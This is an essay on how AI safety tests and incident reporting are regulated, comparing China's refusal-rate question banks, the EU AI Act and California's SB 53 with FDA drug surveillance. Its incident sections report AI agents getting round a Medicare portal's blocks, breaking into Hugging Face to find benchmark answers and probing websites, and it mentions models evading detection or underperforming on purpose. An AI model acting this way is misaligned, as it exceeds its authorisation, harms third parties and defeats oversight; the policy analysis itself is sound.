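The limit on wrongful refusals is good test design because, without it, a model could get a perfect refusal score by refusing everything. The questions a model has to answer include ones about China's political system, history and culture, the subjects a nervous company would be most tempted to block.

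Only some of these figures are mandatory. In the 2024 document, the pass marks are mandatory, but the question bank sizes and monthly updates are recommendations. A company can ignore these recommendations and still report that it fully meets the requirements. The 2025 standard keeps the 90 percent pass mark in its main requirements and moves most of the other figures, including the refusal rates, to an appendix "for reference". The main text simply tells companies to refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously meant to draw out illegal content, and to answer the rest.

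The 2025 standard also lets each company decide how many illegal or unhealthy inputs a user can enter before the company must act against them, for example by suspending the service. In 2024, the limit was three in a row or five in a day. The appendix became much more detailed, as Schuett and colleagues would have expected, but some of the main requirements became looser.

### What the Chinese figures leave open

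The pass mark is exactly 90 percent, but nobody has specified how hard the questions must be. Under the 2024 document, a company writes the questions and can either run the assessment itself or hire someone to do it. If the company does the work in-house, three people in positions of responsibility, including its legal representative, sign the report. If the service fails a requirement, the company has to explain why. It can then argue that another measure works just as well, or describe how it plans to comply later.

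A company seeking an easy pass could therefore fill its bank with blunt questions that its filters already catch. Officials can use the same document to judge a service, and easy questions will help the company less if officials test the service with their own. The 2025 standard also suggests that companies use a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then test it again. That clause includes no instruction to keep the training questions out of the final test, so the kind of leak that ruined SWE-bench Verified may also affect these results.

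A model can also fail completely on one subject and still have a high average score. Suppose a bank of 2,000 questions includes the recommended minimum of 50 on ethnic hatred. A model that gives unacceptable answers to all 50 loses only 2.5 percentage points. If it failed every question on four such risks, with 50 questions each, and answered the rest acceptably, it would score 90 percent.

A separate pass mark for each risk would prevent this, but the samples are too small to support strict marks. A random sample of 1,000 questions would include about 25 on ethnic hatred. Even if all 25 answers were acceptable, the company could be 95 percent confident only that the model fails on fewer than about 11 percent of such questions.

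### Which hazards suit a question bank

Question banks work best for harms that a checker can recognise in a single answer and that do limited damage each time. Insults, discrimination, pornography and the political speech that the Chinese government forbids mostly fit this description. If one answer in ten is offensive, the service is bad, but the company can correct it after complaints.

Chinese officials also knew which content they wanted to suppress before they had any models to test. The 2024 document refers to existing rules on online content, which define 11 types of illegal information and nine types of "unhealthy" information. The argument that regulators know too little is therefore weakest here, although AI companies did help turn the list into a test. Alibaba, Huawei and DeepSeek were among the organisations that drafted the 2025 standard.

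Checking a sample of answers against a pass mark is a poor way to test for rare and severe harms. A pass mark that allows one bad answer in ten would make no sense when a bad answer could help someone start an epidemic. In 2024, TC260 urged companies to be cautious about AI that may be able to deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to watch for its use in writing malware or making biological or chemical weapons. But it set no question bank, sample or pass mark for these dangers, and the requirements in the 2025 standard omit the warning.

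A question bank is also used to judge what a model writes, but some of the worst failures are actions an agent takes over many steps. A model could pass every test in the table and still break into another company's network, as OpenAI's agents did in July.

Companies also may not follow the rules closely. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, which translated the 2025 standard into English, considers it unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are, because Chinese AI companies compete fiercely and replace their models quickly.

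### Duties without methods in the AI Act

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act applies to general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk", a category that covers the most capable ones. Their developers must evaluate them using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. Developers must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The article does not specify a sample size or a pass mark.

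The phrase "state of the art" lets the duty keep up with the field. If researchers find a better way to draw out a model's abilities, developers have to take it into account, without Parliament having to amend the law. But the phrase is in tension with "standardised", because a protocol that many organisations have agreed on is unlikely to be the newest. In 2024, Paskov and colleagues found no agreed protocols to follow.

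Developers can use the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted in 2025, to show that they comply. Its safety and security chapter asks for evaluations with internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, three of the four qualities that Paskov and colleagues proposed. Testers should try at least as hard to draw out dangerous abilities as a realistic attacker would, and should guard against a model that underperforms on purpose. They need enough time, computing power and access. Developers should normally also bring in independent evaluators.

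The chapter is quite close to the "slightly more detailed" rule that Schuett and colleagues recommended. It gives more detail than Article 55 on what makes a test good, but each developer still defines the levels of risk it will accept. European developers have more guidance on how to test than Chinese companies, which choose their own questions but must meet a pass mark set by officials.

The Code has little legal force. Codes of practice don't give developers a *presumption of conformity*, according to the recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Under such a presumption, authorities treat a company as complying with the law because it has followed an approved text. Developers can still rely on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate. The regulation also removed the Commission's power to approve the Code through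 a binding legal act. The Commission now publishes an assessment of whether the Code is adequate.

The amended article requires the Commission and a board of national representatives to monitor the Code "regularly", but sets no interval. The lack of an interval matters more for the Code's list of risks, which somebody has to revise, than for the parts that refer to the state of the art. Under the AI Act, the Commission's AI Office is also supposed to encourage revisions, particularly as new standards emerge.

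The Omnibus takes the same approach in a newer rule, which bans AI systems that generate realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. Legislators described the hazard in detail, specifying the parts of the body and making an exception for cartoons. But if a system isn't intended for this purpose, its provider needs only "reasonable and adequate" safeguards against foreseeable misuse. The recitals treat safeguards as adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such images or make them sufficiently unlikely.

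A Chinese official might instead have asked for a 95 percent refusal rate. A company would then be more certain of what the rule required, but it could meet the target by using easy questions. The European wording is harder to evade this way, but a company may not learn what "sufficiently" means until an authority or a court disagrees with its interpretation.

### Powers over models already on the market

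Most of the AI Act began to apply on 2 August 2026. The Omnibus did not change that general date, as a timeline from the privacy think tank FPF (2026) shows. Since that date, the Commission has been able to enforce the duties on general-purpose models. It can demand documents from a developer. If the documents are not enough to judge compliance, or if it suspects a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can then require the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

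These powers partly make up for the lack of a written test. The Commission can act on a serious risk that nobody thought of in 2024, because it doesn't have to show the model failed a particular test. By December 2026 it had held the powers for only four months, too short a time to judge how well they work. They would do little about copies of a model that people have already downloaded.

The Omnibus gave the AI Office further powers over products such as a chatbot that a developer builds on its own model. Its officials can enter business premises, copy records, order companies to provide access to their systems, and impose fines. A national authority that suspects a violation can ask the AI Office to intervene, and the AI Office has up to four months to say whether it will. Models can improve considerably in that time, but the AI Office can act sooner by starting an investigation on its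 own initiative.

It will need people who can run an evaluation or recognise a bad one. The Omnibus calls for enough permanent staff with technical expertise, but leaves their funding to the EU's ordinary budget process. CAISI's difficulties in the United States suggest that the staff may be harder to get than the powers.

### The standards that were not ready

The AI Act sets separate duties for "high-risk" systems. These include software for certain sensitive uses, such as sorting job applications, and AI that serves as a safety component in products such as medical devices. The duties are broad. For example, a high-risk system must have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, so somebody has to decide what level is appropriate for software that sorts job applications.

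That task falls largely to two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC. Their joint committee on AI, founded in 2021, includes people from industry, small companies, universities and campaign groups. Experts draft a standard, a working group comments on it, the draft goes out for public enquiry, and the members normally hold a formal vote. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission then checks whether the published standard reflects the law. If it does, the Commission lists it in the EU's Official Journal, and companies that follow it gain the presumption of conformity.

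Legislators had set the high-risk duties to begin on 2 August 2026. CEN and CENELEC (2025) announced emergency measures less than ten months before that date. A small group of experts would finish the six most delayed drafts. If the public enquiry on a draft went well, the organisations would skip the formal vote and save any comments for the next version, which the committee would start preparing as soon as the first came out. Even with these shortcuts, they aimed to have the standards ready only in the last quarter of 2026, after the duties were due to start.

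The law firm CMS reports that several committee members warned the shortcuts could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences. But AI changes so fast that publishing a first version with known faults and revising it promptly may be more useful than publishing a carefully negotiated text two years later.

Parliament and the Council then postponed the high-risk duties through the Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties would have begun. The new start dates are 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

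Some products will be exempt from the duties for longer than that. If a company lawfully sells the first unit of a high-risk system before the relevant date, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. A recruitment program first sold in November 2027 could therefore stay on the market for years without meeting them. The postponement also affects which products a later correction can apply to.

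### The fallback nobody had ready

Under Article 41 of the AI Act, the Commission can write *common specifications*, which are its own technical rules, if the standards organisations refuse its request for a standard, miss the deadline or deliver something inadequate. Companies that follow these specifications gain the same presumption of conformity as they would from a harmonised standard, while those that use another method have to show that it works at least as well. Once a suitable harmonised standard appears in the Official Journal, the Commission has to repeal the specifications that the standard covers.

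This fallback should have protected the timetable, but the Omnibus lists common specifications among the things that were late, along with the standards, other guidance and the national authorities that would enforce the rules. To use the fallback, the Commission has to do the work it had handed to the standards organisations, probably with fewer experts and less time. It is therefore more useful when an organisation refuses to write a standard than when nobody knows what to put in it.

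### Whether knowledge or process caused the delay

The delay could be evidence that regulators can't specify AI tests in advance. The six most delayed drafts were still at an early stage, in which the small group had to finish them before the working groups gave their final comments. The formal vote was still far off, so it can't have caused the delay.

The standard that did get finished, EN 18286, covers quality management systems. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology rules, lists it as adopted on 12 July 2026 and in force from 14 October. It may have been finished because it covers how a company organises its work, which is easier to write down than a valid measurement of how an AI system fails. One standard is thin evidence, though, and this one may have started earlier or attracted fewer disputes.

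Another explanation for the delay is that the experts knew enough to write the standards but the process was too slow. Governments were also late to appoint national authorities, which doesn't require knowing how AI systems fail. CEN and CENELEC chose procedural remedies, a smaller drafting group and one fewer vote, which would help only if the experts could write the standards once fewer people had to agree. The organisations say the committee had the widest participation ever in European AI standardisation, which probably slowed agreement.

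China's committee moved faster than the European experts, releasing a preliminary draft of its requirements in October 2023 and the final document in February 2024. But its test was easier to write because it covered content that the state already prohibited, and the committee left the hardest part, writing the questions, to the companies. Its speed shows that a committee can put numbers in an AI test quickly, but not that European experts could have written good tests for every high-risk use in the same time.

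Using a smaller drafting group to speed up the work is also unlikely to satisfy people who already question the process. An organisation that complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, had questioned the Commission in January 2025 about transparency rules at CEN and CENELEC and the mix of experts on the AI committee.

The AI Act's timetable is the best evidence for the process explanation. The duties on general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, a year before the high-risk duties were due, although no harmonised standard existed for them either. Testers know less about frontier models than about a program that sorts job applications. If a lack of knowledge were enough to stop a rule from taking effect, we would expect legislators to have postponed the frontier duties first. Those duties could start because developers could use the Code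 of Practice in the meantime, and because the Code called for good methods instead of fixed results.

The rules for frontier models therefore seem to be so general because of ignorance, while the high-risk rules were postponed more because of how legislators arranged the work. They set a date for the duties to take effect and relied on an outside committee to finish the details by then, but provided no interim text for companies to use if the committee was late.

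The Omnibus repeats much of that arrangement. The new dates are fixed, but the recitals say only that the Commission "should ensure" that supporting measures are in place in time. The Omnibus also requires the Commission to request a further set of standards to help companies comply with the AI Act and existing product laws together. These are supposed to build on the first set, so any further delay to the first set will delay them too.

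## How failures are found after release

A regulator can correct a faulty test only after learning that a product which passed it has done harm. Drug and device regulators find out mainly by collecting reports from people who suspect a product has caused harm, requiring companies to do further studies, using patient registries, and searching health records for patterns. AI regulators have begun with reports, mostly from developers.

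### Reports from doctors, patients and companies

In the United States, doctors and patients who suspect that a drug has caused harm can report it to the FDA or the manufacturer. Their reports are voluntary, but manufacturers must pass on the ones they receive, according to RAPS's *FDA launches searchable adverse event database*. The FDA says about 95 percent of reports reach it through manufacturers, so it relies heavily on companies to collect complaints about their own products. It also says its drug database, FAERS, holds about 24 million reports dating back to 1969.

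A separate database, MAUDE, covers medical devices. Device makers must also report malfunctions that hurt nobody if a repeat would be likely to kill or seriously injure someone. In March 2026, the FDA launched a single system to replace these two databases and five others, which it says together received about 6 million reports a year.

Voluntary reports work well for detecting unusual events. If a healthy 25-year-old's liver fails a week after she starts a new drug, her doctor will probably suspect the drug. But suppose a drug raises the yearly rate of heart attacks among 70-year-olds from 2 to 3 percent. Each doctor sees only a few of these patients, and heart attacks are common at that age, so doctors have little reason to report them.

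Most harm also goes unreported, though nobody knows exactly how much. IntuitionLabs' *The FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS) Explained*, a technology vendor's guide, cites studies that estimate the share of serious events reported at anywhere from under 1 percent to 10 percent. At those rates, 50 reports could represent 500 cases or more than 5,000.

The database doesn't record how many people took each drug either. Suppose drug A has 200 reports and 10 million users, while drug B has 50 reports and 100,000 users. Drug B has 25 times as many reports per user, but drug A looks worse in the database because it has more reports in total. The FDA says the number of reports also changes for reasons unrelated to safety, such as media attention, lawsuits and how long a drug has been on sale. It warns that reports alone don't show that the drug caused the event.

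The new system publishes reports almost immediately instead of every quarter. It also includes device reports going back to 1986, whereas MAUDE offered only the last decade, according to Morgan Lewis' *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026). The law firm warns clients that easier access may lead more people to misread the data. Faster publication should help outsiders notice clusters of harm sooner, but the data will still omit unreported incidents and the number of users.

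### Follow-up studies, registries and searches of health records

When reports suggest a safety problem but aren't enough to confirm it, the FDA can require the company to run a study. A good study has a comparison group, so it can detect an increase in heart attacks that individual doctors would miss. It can also last longer than the trials done before approval.

But a company that is already selling the product has little reason to finish its studies quickly. Five years after the 2008 approvals that Carpenter and Ezell mention, companies had fulfilled only 31 percent of their study commitments. Some of the unfinished studies may not have been due yet, but five years is longer than most AI models stay in use. A regulator that let a developer release a model in return for a later study would need to give the developer a stronger incentive, such as a permission that expires if the results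 don't arrive.

A registry lists the people who have received a treatment and follows them over time. It is especially useful for implants, which may fail years after the operation. Unlike FAERS, a registry counts the users, so it can show how often a treatment fails. If 300 of 10,000 people with one artificial hip needed a second operation within five years, and only 100 of 10,000 with another, surgeons have good reason to examine the first hip. But somebody has to set up the registry before the harm appears, and the results may mislead if hospitals with poor records stay out or if patients who do badly stop attending.

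The FDA can also look for harm itself, using its Sentinel system to search insurance claims and other health records. An analyst could take 200,000 people who started a new diabetes drug and 200,000 similar people who started an older one, and count the heart attacks in each group. This doesn't require any doctor to suspect the drug. But the comparison can mislead if doctors gave the new drug to sicker patients, and the records omit any harm for which people never sought treatment. The analyst also usually has to decide which harm to look for, so Sentinel is better at checking a suspicion than at discovering a new kind of injury.

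### What AI developers have to report

California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act both require developers to report incidents, but they define and handle incidents differently. The table draws on the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) and two accounts of the European rules, ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026) and Mondaq's *European Commission Issues Draft Guidance Issued On Serious Incident Reporting* (2025).

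| | California, frontier models | EU, general-purpose models with systemic risk | EU, high-risk systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| What developers report | Death or injury from loss of control of a model, or from theft of or tampering with its weights; catastrophic harm; a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk | Serious incidents | Death or serious harm to health; serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment |
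| Who receives the report | The state's Office of Emergency Services | The European Commission | National authorities |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | "Without undue delay" | 2 to 15 days, depending on the incident |

The Omnibus postponed the EU's reporting duty for high-risk systems along with the other high-risk rules. For the most capable general-purpose models, the voluntary Code of Practice sets reporting deadlines that the AI Act does not, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

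California's definition of catastrophic risk covers only incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the state decided that the break-in did not meet the reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). OpenAI has since asked for a broader law, with wording that would cover the break-in. Under its proposal, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, developers would monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass another company's security and expose its confidential information.

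The European duty is broader, but lawyers disagree about whether it covers models still in testing. The AI Act generally exempts research and testing before a product goes on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that experts therefore think the Act doesn't apply to the summer's break-ins, while a Commission official argues that it can apply if a model escapes from a test and affects the European market. OpenAI and Anthropic avoided the question at first by telling the Commission about their incidents before telling the public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Regulators can't count on companies to volunteer such reports when an incident is more embarrassing or nobody else knows about it.

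### Who can see the reports, and who can make them

Anyone can search the FDA's reports, but California exempts its AI incident reports from public records requests. Officials may share them with the legislature, the governor and the federal government. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymized summary each year, according to the section of the law reproduced by CounselStack. The copies that legislators receive may omit information that companies claim as trade secrets, CalMatters (2025) reports.

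Some of this secrecy is justified because a detailed account of a break-in could help somebody repeat it. But it also makes outside researchers less likely to notice when two companies' models fail in the same way. The state also has no systematic way to check that companies report what they should. ARI, a group that campaigns for stricter AI rules, expects enforcement to depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions (*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard*, 2025).

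*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later laws, so that policymakers are less likely to act too early or too late. On that view, a high reporting threshold defeats part of the law's purpose, because the officials who need evidence to write the next rule receive it only once an incident is very serious. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks, so the choice of threshold matters outside California too.

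An ordinary person who suspects that a drug has hurt them can report it to the FDA. California also accepts reports from the public, but only about the same severe incidents, and the state must review developers' reports while it merely *may* review the public's. The EU has opened three channels, which Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes:

- People who work with a developer can report anonymously through a whistleblower tool.
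- Companies that build products on another company's model can complain about that model's developer.
- Members of the public can complain about AI systems under the AI Office's authority, but not about breaches of the duties on general-purpose models.

All of these exist to catch broken rules, so none is quite like the FDA's reports. A drug can injure someone even if no company broke a rule, and so can an AI model.

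### The incidents of 2026

Several AI models gained access to other people's systems in 2026, and the dates show how long it took anyone to notice. The Gemini date is less certain than the others. It comes from *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, an article on the Ukrainian local news site bzh.life.

| Incident | When it happened | When and by whom it was noticed | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
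| Anthropic's models enter three organisations' systems | From April | July, by Anthropic | 30 July |
| Google's Gemini enters three companies' systems | May | bzh.life gives no date or discoverer | September |
| Agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's use a German wiki as a noticeboard | 11 May to 2 July | Four outside researchers | By 7 September |
| OpenAI's agent enters an Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | Mid-August, by OpenAI | 10 September to the agency, 24 September to the public |
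| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July; Hardwareluxx dates the start to 9 July | By 16 July, by Hugging Face; OpenAI traced it to its agents on 20 July | 16 July by Hugging Face; OpenAI later in July |

Hugging Face noticed its break-in fastest, within days. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) recounts that the company detected an intrusion into its data-processing systems. It later reconstructed about 17,600 of the agents' actions. Its discovery seems to have led to others. Anthropic reviewed more than 140,000 of its test runs and found three incidents. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), a blog post that draws on OpenAI's account and the *Guardian*'s, reports that OpenAI found the Medicare access while reviewing earlier training and testing because of the Hugging Face break-in. If Hugging Face had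 kept worse records, the other break-ins might have stayed hidden for much longer.

Tom's Hardware's *Australia says OpenAI took 84 days to email* describes both the delay in the Medicare case and the incident itself. OpenAI had asked an internal model to research public spending on medicines. A portal that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, repeatedly blocked the model. The model found a way around the blocks and reached both public and non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had read patients' records.

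OpenAI took about two months to notice, and almost four more weeks to email the agency that runs the portal. The email went to a public inbox that staff checked once a day. They read it on 11 September, alerted Australia's cyber security authorities on 15 September and first contacted OpenAI for details on 22 September. OpenAI has said it wanted to finish its investigation before giving a detailed account, and that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

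A 15-day limit like California's would have brought the email forward by perhaps ten days. It would not have shortened the two months before the developer discovered the incident, because the limit runs from discovery. To shorten that period, a regulator would have to require developers to monitor their models continuously or search their records at set intervals. The Australian government's delay also suggests that a reporting duty needs an office ready to receive the reports.

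### Whether earlier tests had covered these failures

In at least four of the five cases, the models entered systems without authorisation while taking part in tests that measured something else. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were looking for the answers to ExploitGym, a benchmark of skill in exploiting software flaws. The Medicare agent was supposed to find spending figures. A model could do well at either task while trespassing on someone else's system. OpenAI wrote its test of whether a model stays within its authorised target only after the Hugging Face break-in.

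In Anthropic's case, the fault was partly in the test set-up. A configuration error had connected supposedly isolated test environments to the internet, and Anthropic's models got into outside systems through weak passwords and pages that required no login. An inspector could have found the open connection without testing the models. A regulator that reviews only a model's scores would miss a fault like this, so testing rules need to cover the safety of the test itself.

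These failures happened during developers' own tests and harmed people who weren't customers, so a system that collected complaints only from customers would have missed them too. Drug trials are partly comparable, since a company must watch for harm to the volunteers, but a trial drug doesn't usually injure people outside the trial.

Outsiders can search for this kind of harm, much as Sentinel searches health records. The four researchers who studied the German wiki counted 14,666 changes to 4,584 pages by 3,103 agents. Some of the agents also tried to exploit flaws in the site. Transluce, a group that studies AI systems' behaviour, found three other cases from May and June in which agents probed websites for weaknesses after failing to get information by normal means. The websites belonged to a university library in New Mexico, a public data site and an Australian health statistics agency.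 Diario TI's *Un agente de OpenAI accedió sin autorización a un portal de Medicare* reports that Transluce saw no evidence of a successful break-in and directly linked only two of the three cases to agents attributed to OpenAI.

### What AI surveillance lacks

Developers could supply the count of users that FAERS lacks. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can count every conversation and every task. If people report 30 cases of dangerous medical advice in a month, it matters whether the model answered 3,000 medical questions or 30 million. But California requires incident reports to include only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use. A legislature could add a line to the form for the amount of use.

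Establishing that a particular model caused the harm is harder. A patient can usually name the drug they took, but the user of a travel app may not know that it uses a language model, let alone whose. AI Now Institute's *What can we learn from the FDA model for AI regulation?*, a record of a discussion among former officials, doctors, computer scientists and others, identifies the unclear origin of components as a problem for surveillance and the need to prove causation as a significant barrier to holding anyone liable. Developers could reduce the problem by giving their agents a verifiable identity to present when using other people's systems. This would help with well-behaved products, but an agent that evades other controls might also evade this one.

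The best evidence of what happened is usually in the developer's logs, which record what a model read, wrote and did. Anthropic's review of 140,000 runs shows how useful searching them can be, but Anthropic chose when to search and what to look for. After the Hugging Face break-in, a regulator with the right powers could have ordered all frontier developers to search their logs for unauthorised access and report the results within a few weeks.

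European officials have some of those powers. They can demand documents and interview employees, according to Financial Express' *Europe's stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, and that some asked developers how they monitor models once they are on the market. Asking about monitoring reveals much less than searching the logs would, but the answers should show which companies could search them.

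Logs of customers' conversations also contain private information, and many people would object to a government reading them. The FDA deals with a similar problem in Sentinel by leaving health records with the insurers and hospitals that hold them, which run the FDA's search and send back mostly totals. AI developers could search their own logs in the same way, although an outside auditor would have to check that they ran the search properly.

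Most of this is impossible for models whose weights anyone can download. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) explains that an open licence doesn't exempt the developer of a systemic-risk model from the EU's duty to report serious incidents. But the developer has no logs of what other people do with their copies and can't count the uses, so it may learn of an incident from the news. It also can't withdraw the copies. A regulator could still warn likely victims and help them repair the weaknesses the model exploits, which is closer to a government's response to a computer virus than to a drug recall.

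### Catastrophes and near misses

All of these methods reveal a failure only after it has caused harm. For most drugs, that is tolerable, because a regulator that notices the first hundred injuries can prevent the next thousand. The objection to relying on these methods for AI is that the first serious failure might be so large that correcting the test afterwards would be pointless. Carpenter and Ezell made a version of this objection about engineered pandemics. If a model helps someone start one, a prompt report to regulators in Sacramento or Brussels will help little.

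The usual reply is that disasters tend to follow smaller failures. If one unauthorised break-in in 1,000 did catastrophic damage, a regulator that counted every break-in could start revising its test after the first, while one that counted only catastrophes would typically see hundreds of break-ins before it had a case to study. The events of 2026 fit this reasoning fairly well. Nobody is known to have died in the break-ins, yet they led OpenAI to write a new test and Anthropic to search its old runs. Three state lawmakers, including the one who wrote SB 53, called the Hugging Face case a "warning shot".

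The reply works only if officials hear about the near misses, and SB 53 excludes most of them. Three of its four kinds of incident require death, injury or catastrophic harm. The fourth, a model deceiving its developer, doesn't require harm, but the deception must materially raise catastrophic risk and occur outside tests designed to provoke it. A better rule would follow the one on device malfunctions and require developers to report any incident likely to cause serious harm if it happened again in worse circumstances, such as an agent entering a hospital's systems when it was supposed to be working on a practice network.

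Some catastrophes may also give no useful warning. An agent that breaks into websites leaves traces on other people's computers, and most of its targets will be unimportant. Someone using a model to make a virus, however, leaves few traces outside the conversation, and a failed attempt in a private laboratory may never be discovered. The closest equivalent to a near miss might be a controlled trial in which novices get further than expected, as they did on many of the smaller steps in Hong and colleagues' experiment. A regulator would have to commission such evidence, because nobody will submit it unprompted.

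A fall in reported near misses is hard to interpret, because models may only have become better at avoiding detection, as METR warned about the successors to GPT-5.6 Sol. Regulators could compare developers' reports with what outsiders find on wikis, servers and public websites. If developers report fewer near misses but outsiders don't find fewer, the developers' monitoring has probably got worse.

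## How drug regulators rewrote their tests after harm

A regulator that learns an approved drug is dangerous can restrict or withdraw it, and must also decide whether to change the tests for future drugs. Regulators and legislators changed the tests after harm, or suspected harm, from thalidomide, terfenadine, rofecoxib and rosiglitazone. The quickest change took less than a year and the slowest took 15 years or more, depending on which warning one counts as the first.

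### Law, guidance and negotiation

Three levels of rules determine how a company tests a drug in the United States. The law requires evidence that the drug is safe and effective but leaves out nearly all the detail. FDA guidance describes the evidence the agency expects for a particular kind of drug, such as how many patients should take it for a year. The company and FDA staff then discuss each trial's design, including which patients to recruit and when to stop.

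FDA guidance isn't binding. The word "should" in it marks a recommendation, and a company may propose another way to satisfy the law. But a company that ignores the guidance risks paying for a large trial that the FDA then finds inadequate. *The Landscape of Glucose-Lowering Therapy and Cardiovascular Outcomes* (Nasrallah, Abi Khalil and Refaat, 2017) calls the FDA's 2008 guidance on diabetes drugs a "mandate".

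The FDA can rewrite its own guidance, but only Congress can change the law. Thalidomide, a sedative sold in Europe from 1957, caused severe malformations in thousands of babies, and doctors publicly linked the drug to the malformations in late 1961. Less than a year later, Congress required companies to prove that their drugs work, though that test would not by itself have revealed the danger to unborn children.

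### Approving diabetes drugs on blood sugar

For decades, companies won approval for diabetes drugs by showing that the drugs lowered HbA1c, a blood test measure of a patient's average blood sugar over about three months. HbA1c is a *surrogate endpoint*, an easily measured outcome that stands in for the one that matters. Large trials had shown that lower blood sugar helps protect the small blood vessels in the eyes and kidneys. But heart disease is the leading cause of death among people with type 2 diabetes, and a drug could lower blood sugar while harming the heart.

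Researchers had reported such harm before, and an FDA briefing document (2018) lists the main warnings. In 1970, a trial found that patients taking tolbutamide died of heart and circulatory disease about two and a half times as often as patients on diet alone. In 2005, researchers who pooled five trials of an experimental drug, muraglitazar, found that 1.47 percent of patients taking it had died or had a heart attack or stroke, compared with 0.67 percent of the others. Companies' trials before 2008 still tended to be short and to leave out people with heart disease, according to Nasrallah and colleagues, so they were unlikely to detect such harm.

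The FDA approved rosiglitazone in 1999, and it became the most widely prescribed drug of its type. Several early trials recorded more heart problems among patients taking it. In 2000, the European regulator asked for a long-term study of the drug's effects on the heart, which became the RECORD trial (Lebovitz, 2019, *Thiazolidinediones*). In May 2007, before RECORD had finished, Nissen and Wolski published *Effect of Rosiglitazone on the Risk of Myocardial Infarction and Death*, a meta-analysis combining the results of 42 trials. They counted 86 heart attacks among patients taking rosiglitazone and 72 among patients not taking it.

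The odds ratio was 1.43, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.03 to 1.98. It differs from 86 divided by 72 because a meta-analysis compares patients within each trial before combining the trials. When an event is rare, an odds ratio is nearly the same as a ratio of risks, so the best estimate was that rosiglitazone raised the risk of a heart attack by about 43 percent. The data were compatible with an increase of anywhere from 3 to 98 percent.

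This evidence was weak. According to NEJM Clinician, the trials covered about 28,000 patients but generally lasted only 6 to 12 months, and about 0.6 percent of patients had a heart attack. Critics objected that the risk was only 0.2 percentage points higher with rosiglitazone, and that the analysis left out trials in which nobody had a heart attack. Still, an increase of 0.2 points would mean 2,000 extra heart attacks in a million patients.

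*Rosiglitazone Evaluated for Cardiovascular Outcomes* (2007), which reported the interim results of the RECORD trial that July, found more heart failure but no increase in deaths, and too few heart attacks to draw a conclusion. Rosiglitazone had been on sale for eight years, and its effects on the heart were still uncertain. The FDA's outside advisers voted 20 to 3 that it increased the risk of heart problems, and 22 to 1 to keep it on sale.

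In 2008, the ACCORD trial raised doubt about using blood sugar as a surrogate for patients' health. Patients whose doctors lowered their blood sugar much further than usual had a higher risk of death, with 257 deaths compared with 203 under standard treatment.

### The limits of 1.8 and 1.3

The FDA's advisers met again in July 2008, and in December the agency issued new guidance. It kept HbA1c as the measure of whether a diabetes drug works, but added a separate safety test based on heart attacks, strokes and deaths from heart and circulatory disease. Under the guidance, companies should include older and sicker patients, and an independent committee that doesn't know who had taken the drug should decide which events count. The FDA also expected trials to last longer than the usual three to six months, perhaps at least two years.

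The FDA expected a company to show before approval that the upper end of the 95 percent confidence interval for the risk ratio was below 1.8. If the upper end was between 1.3 and 1.8, the FDA could approve the drug, but the company would generally have to run another trial to show that it was below 1.3. Most of the advisers had thought a limit between 1.2 and 1.4 reasonable.

The width of the interval depends mainly on how many events occur, not on how many patients take part. For a trial with two equal groups and *N* events in total, a good approximation is:

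*upper end = risk ratio × e^(3.92 ÷ √N)*

The table applies this to invented trials.

| Events on the drug | Events on placebo | Risk ratio | 95 percent interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 1.0 | 0.54 to 1.86 | Too uncertain for approval |
| 50 | 50 | 1.0 | 0.68 to 1.48 | Can go on sale while a larger trial runs |
| 500 | 500 | 1.0 | 0.88 to 1.13 | Meets both limits |
| 300 | 200 | 1.5 | 1.25 to 1.79 | Meets the limit of 1.8, but the risk is probably real |

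The FDA warned in its guidance that a best estimate of 1.5 for the risk ratio would not be reassuring even if the upper end of the confidence interval was below 1.8, so officials still had to use judgement.

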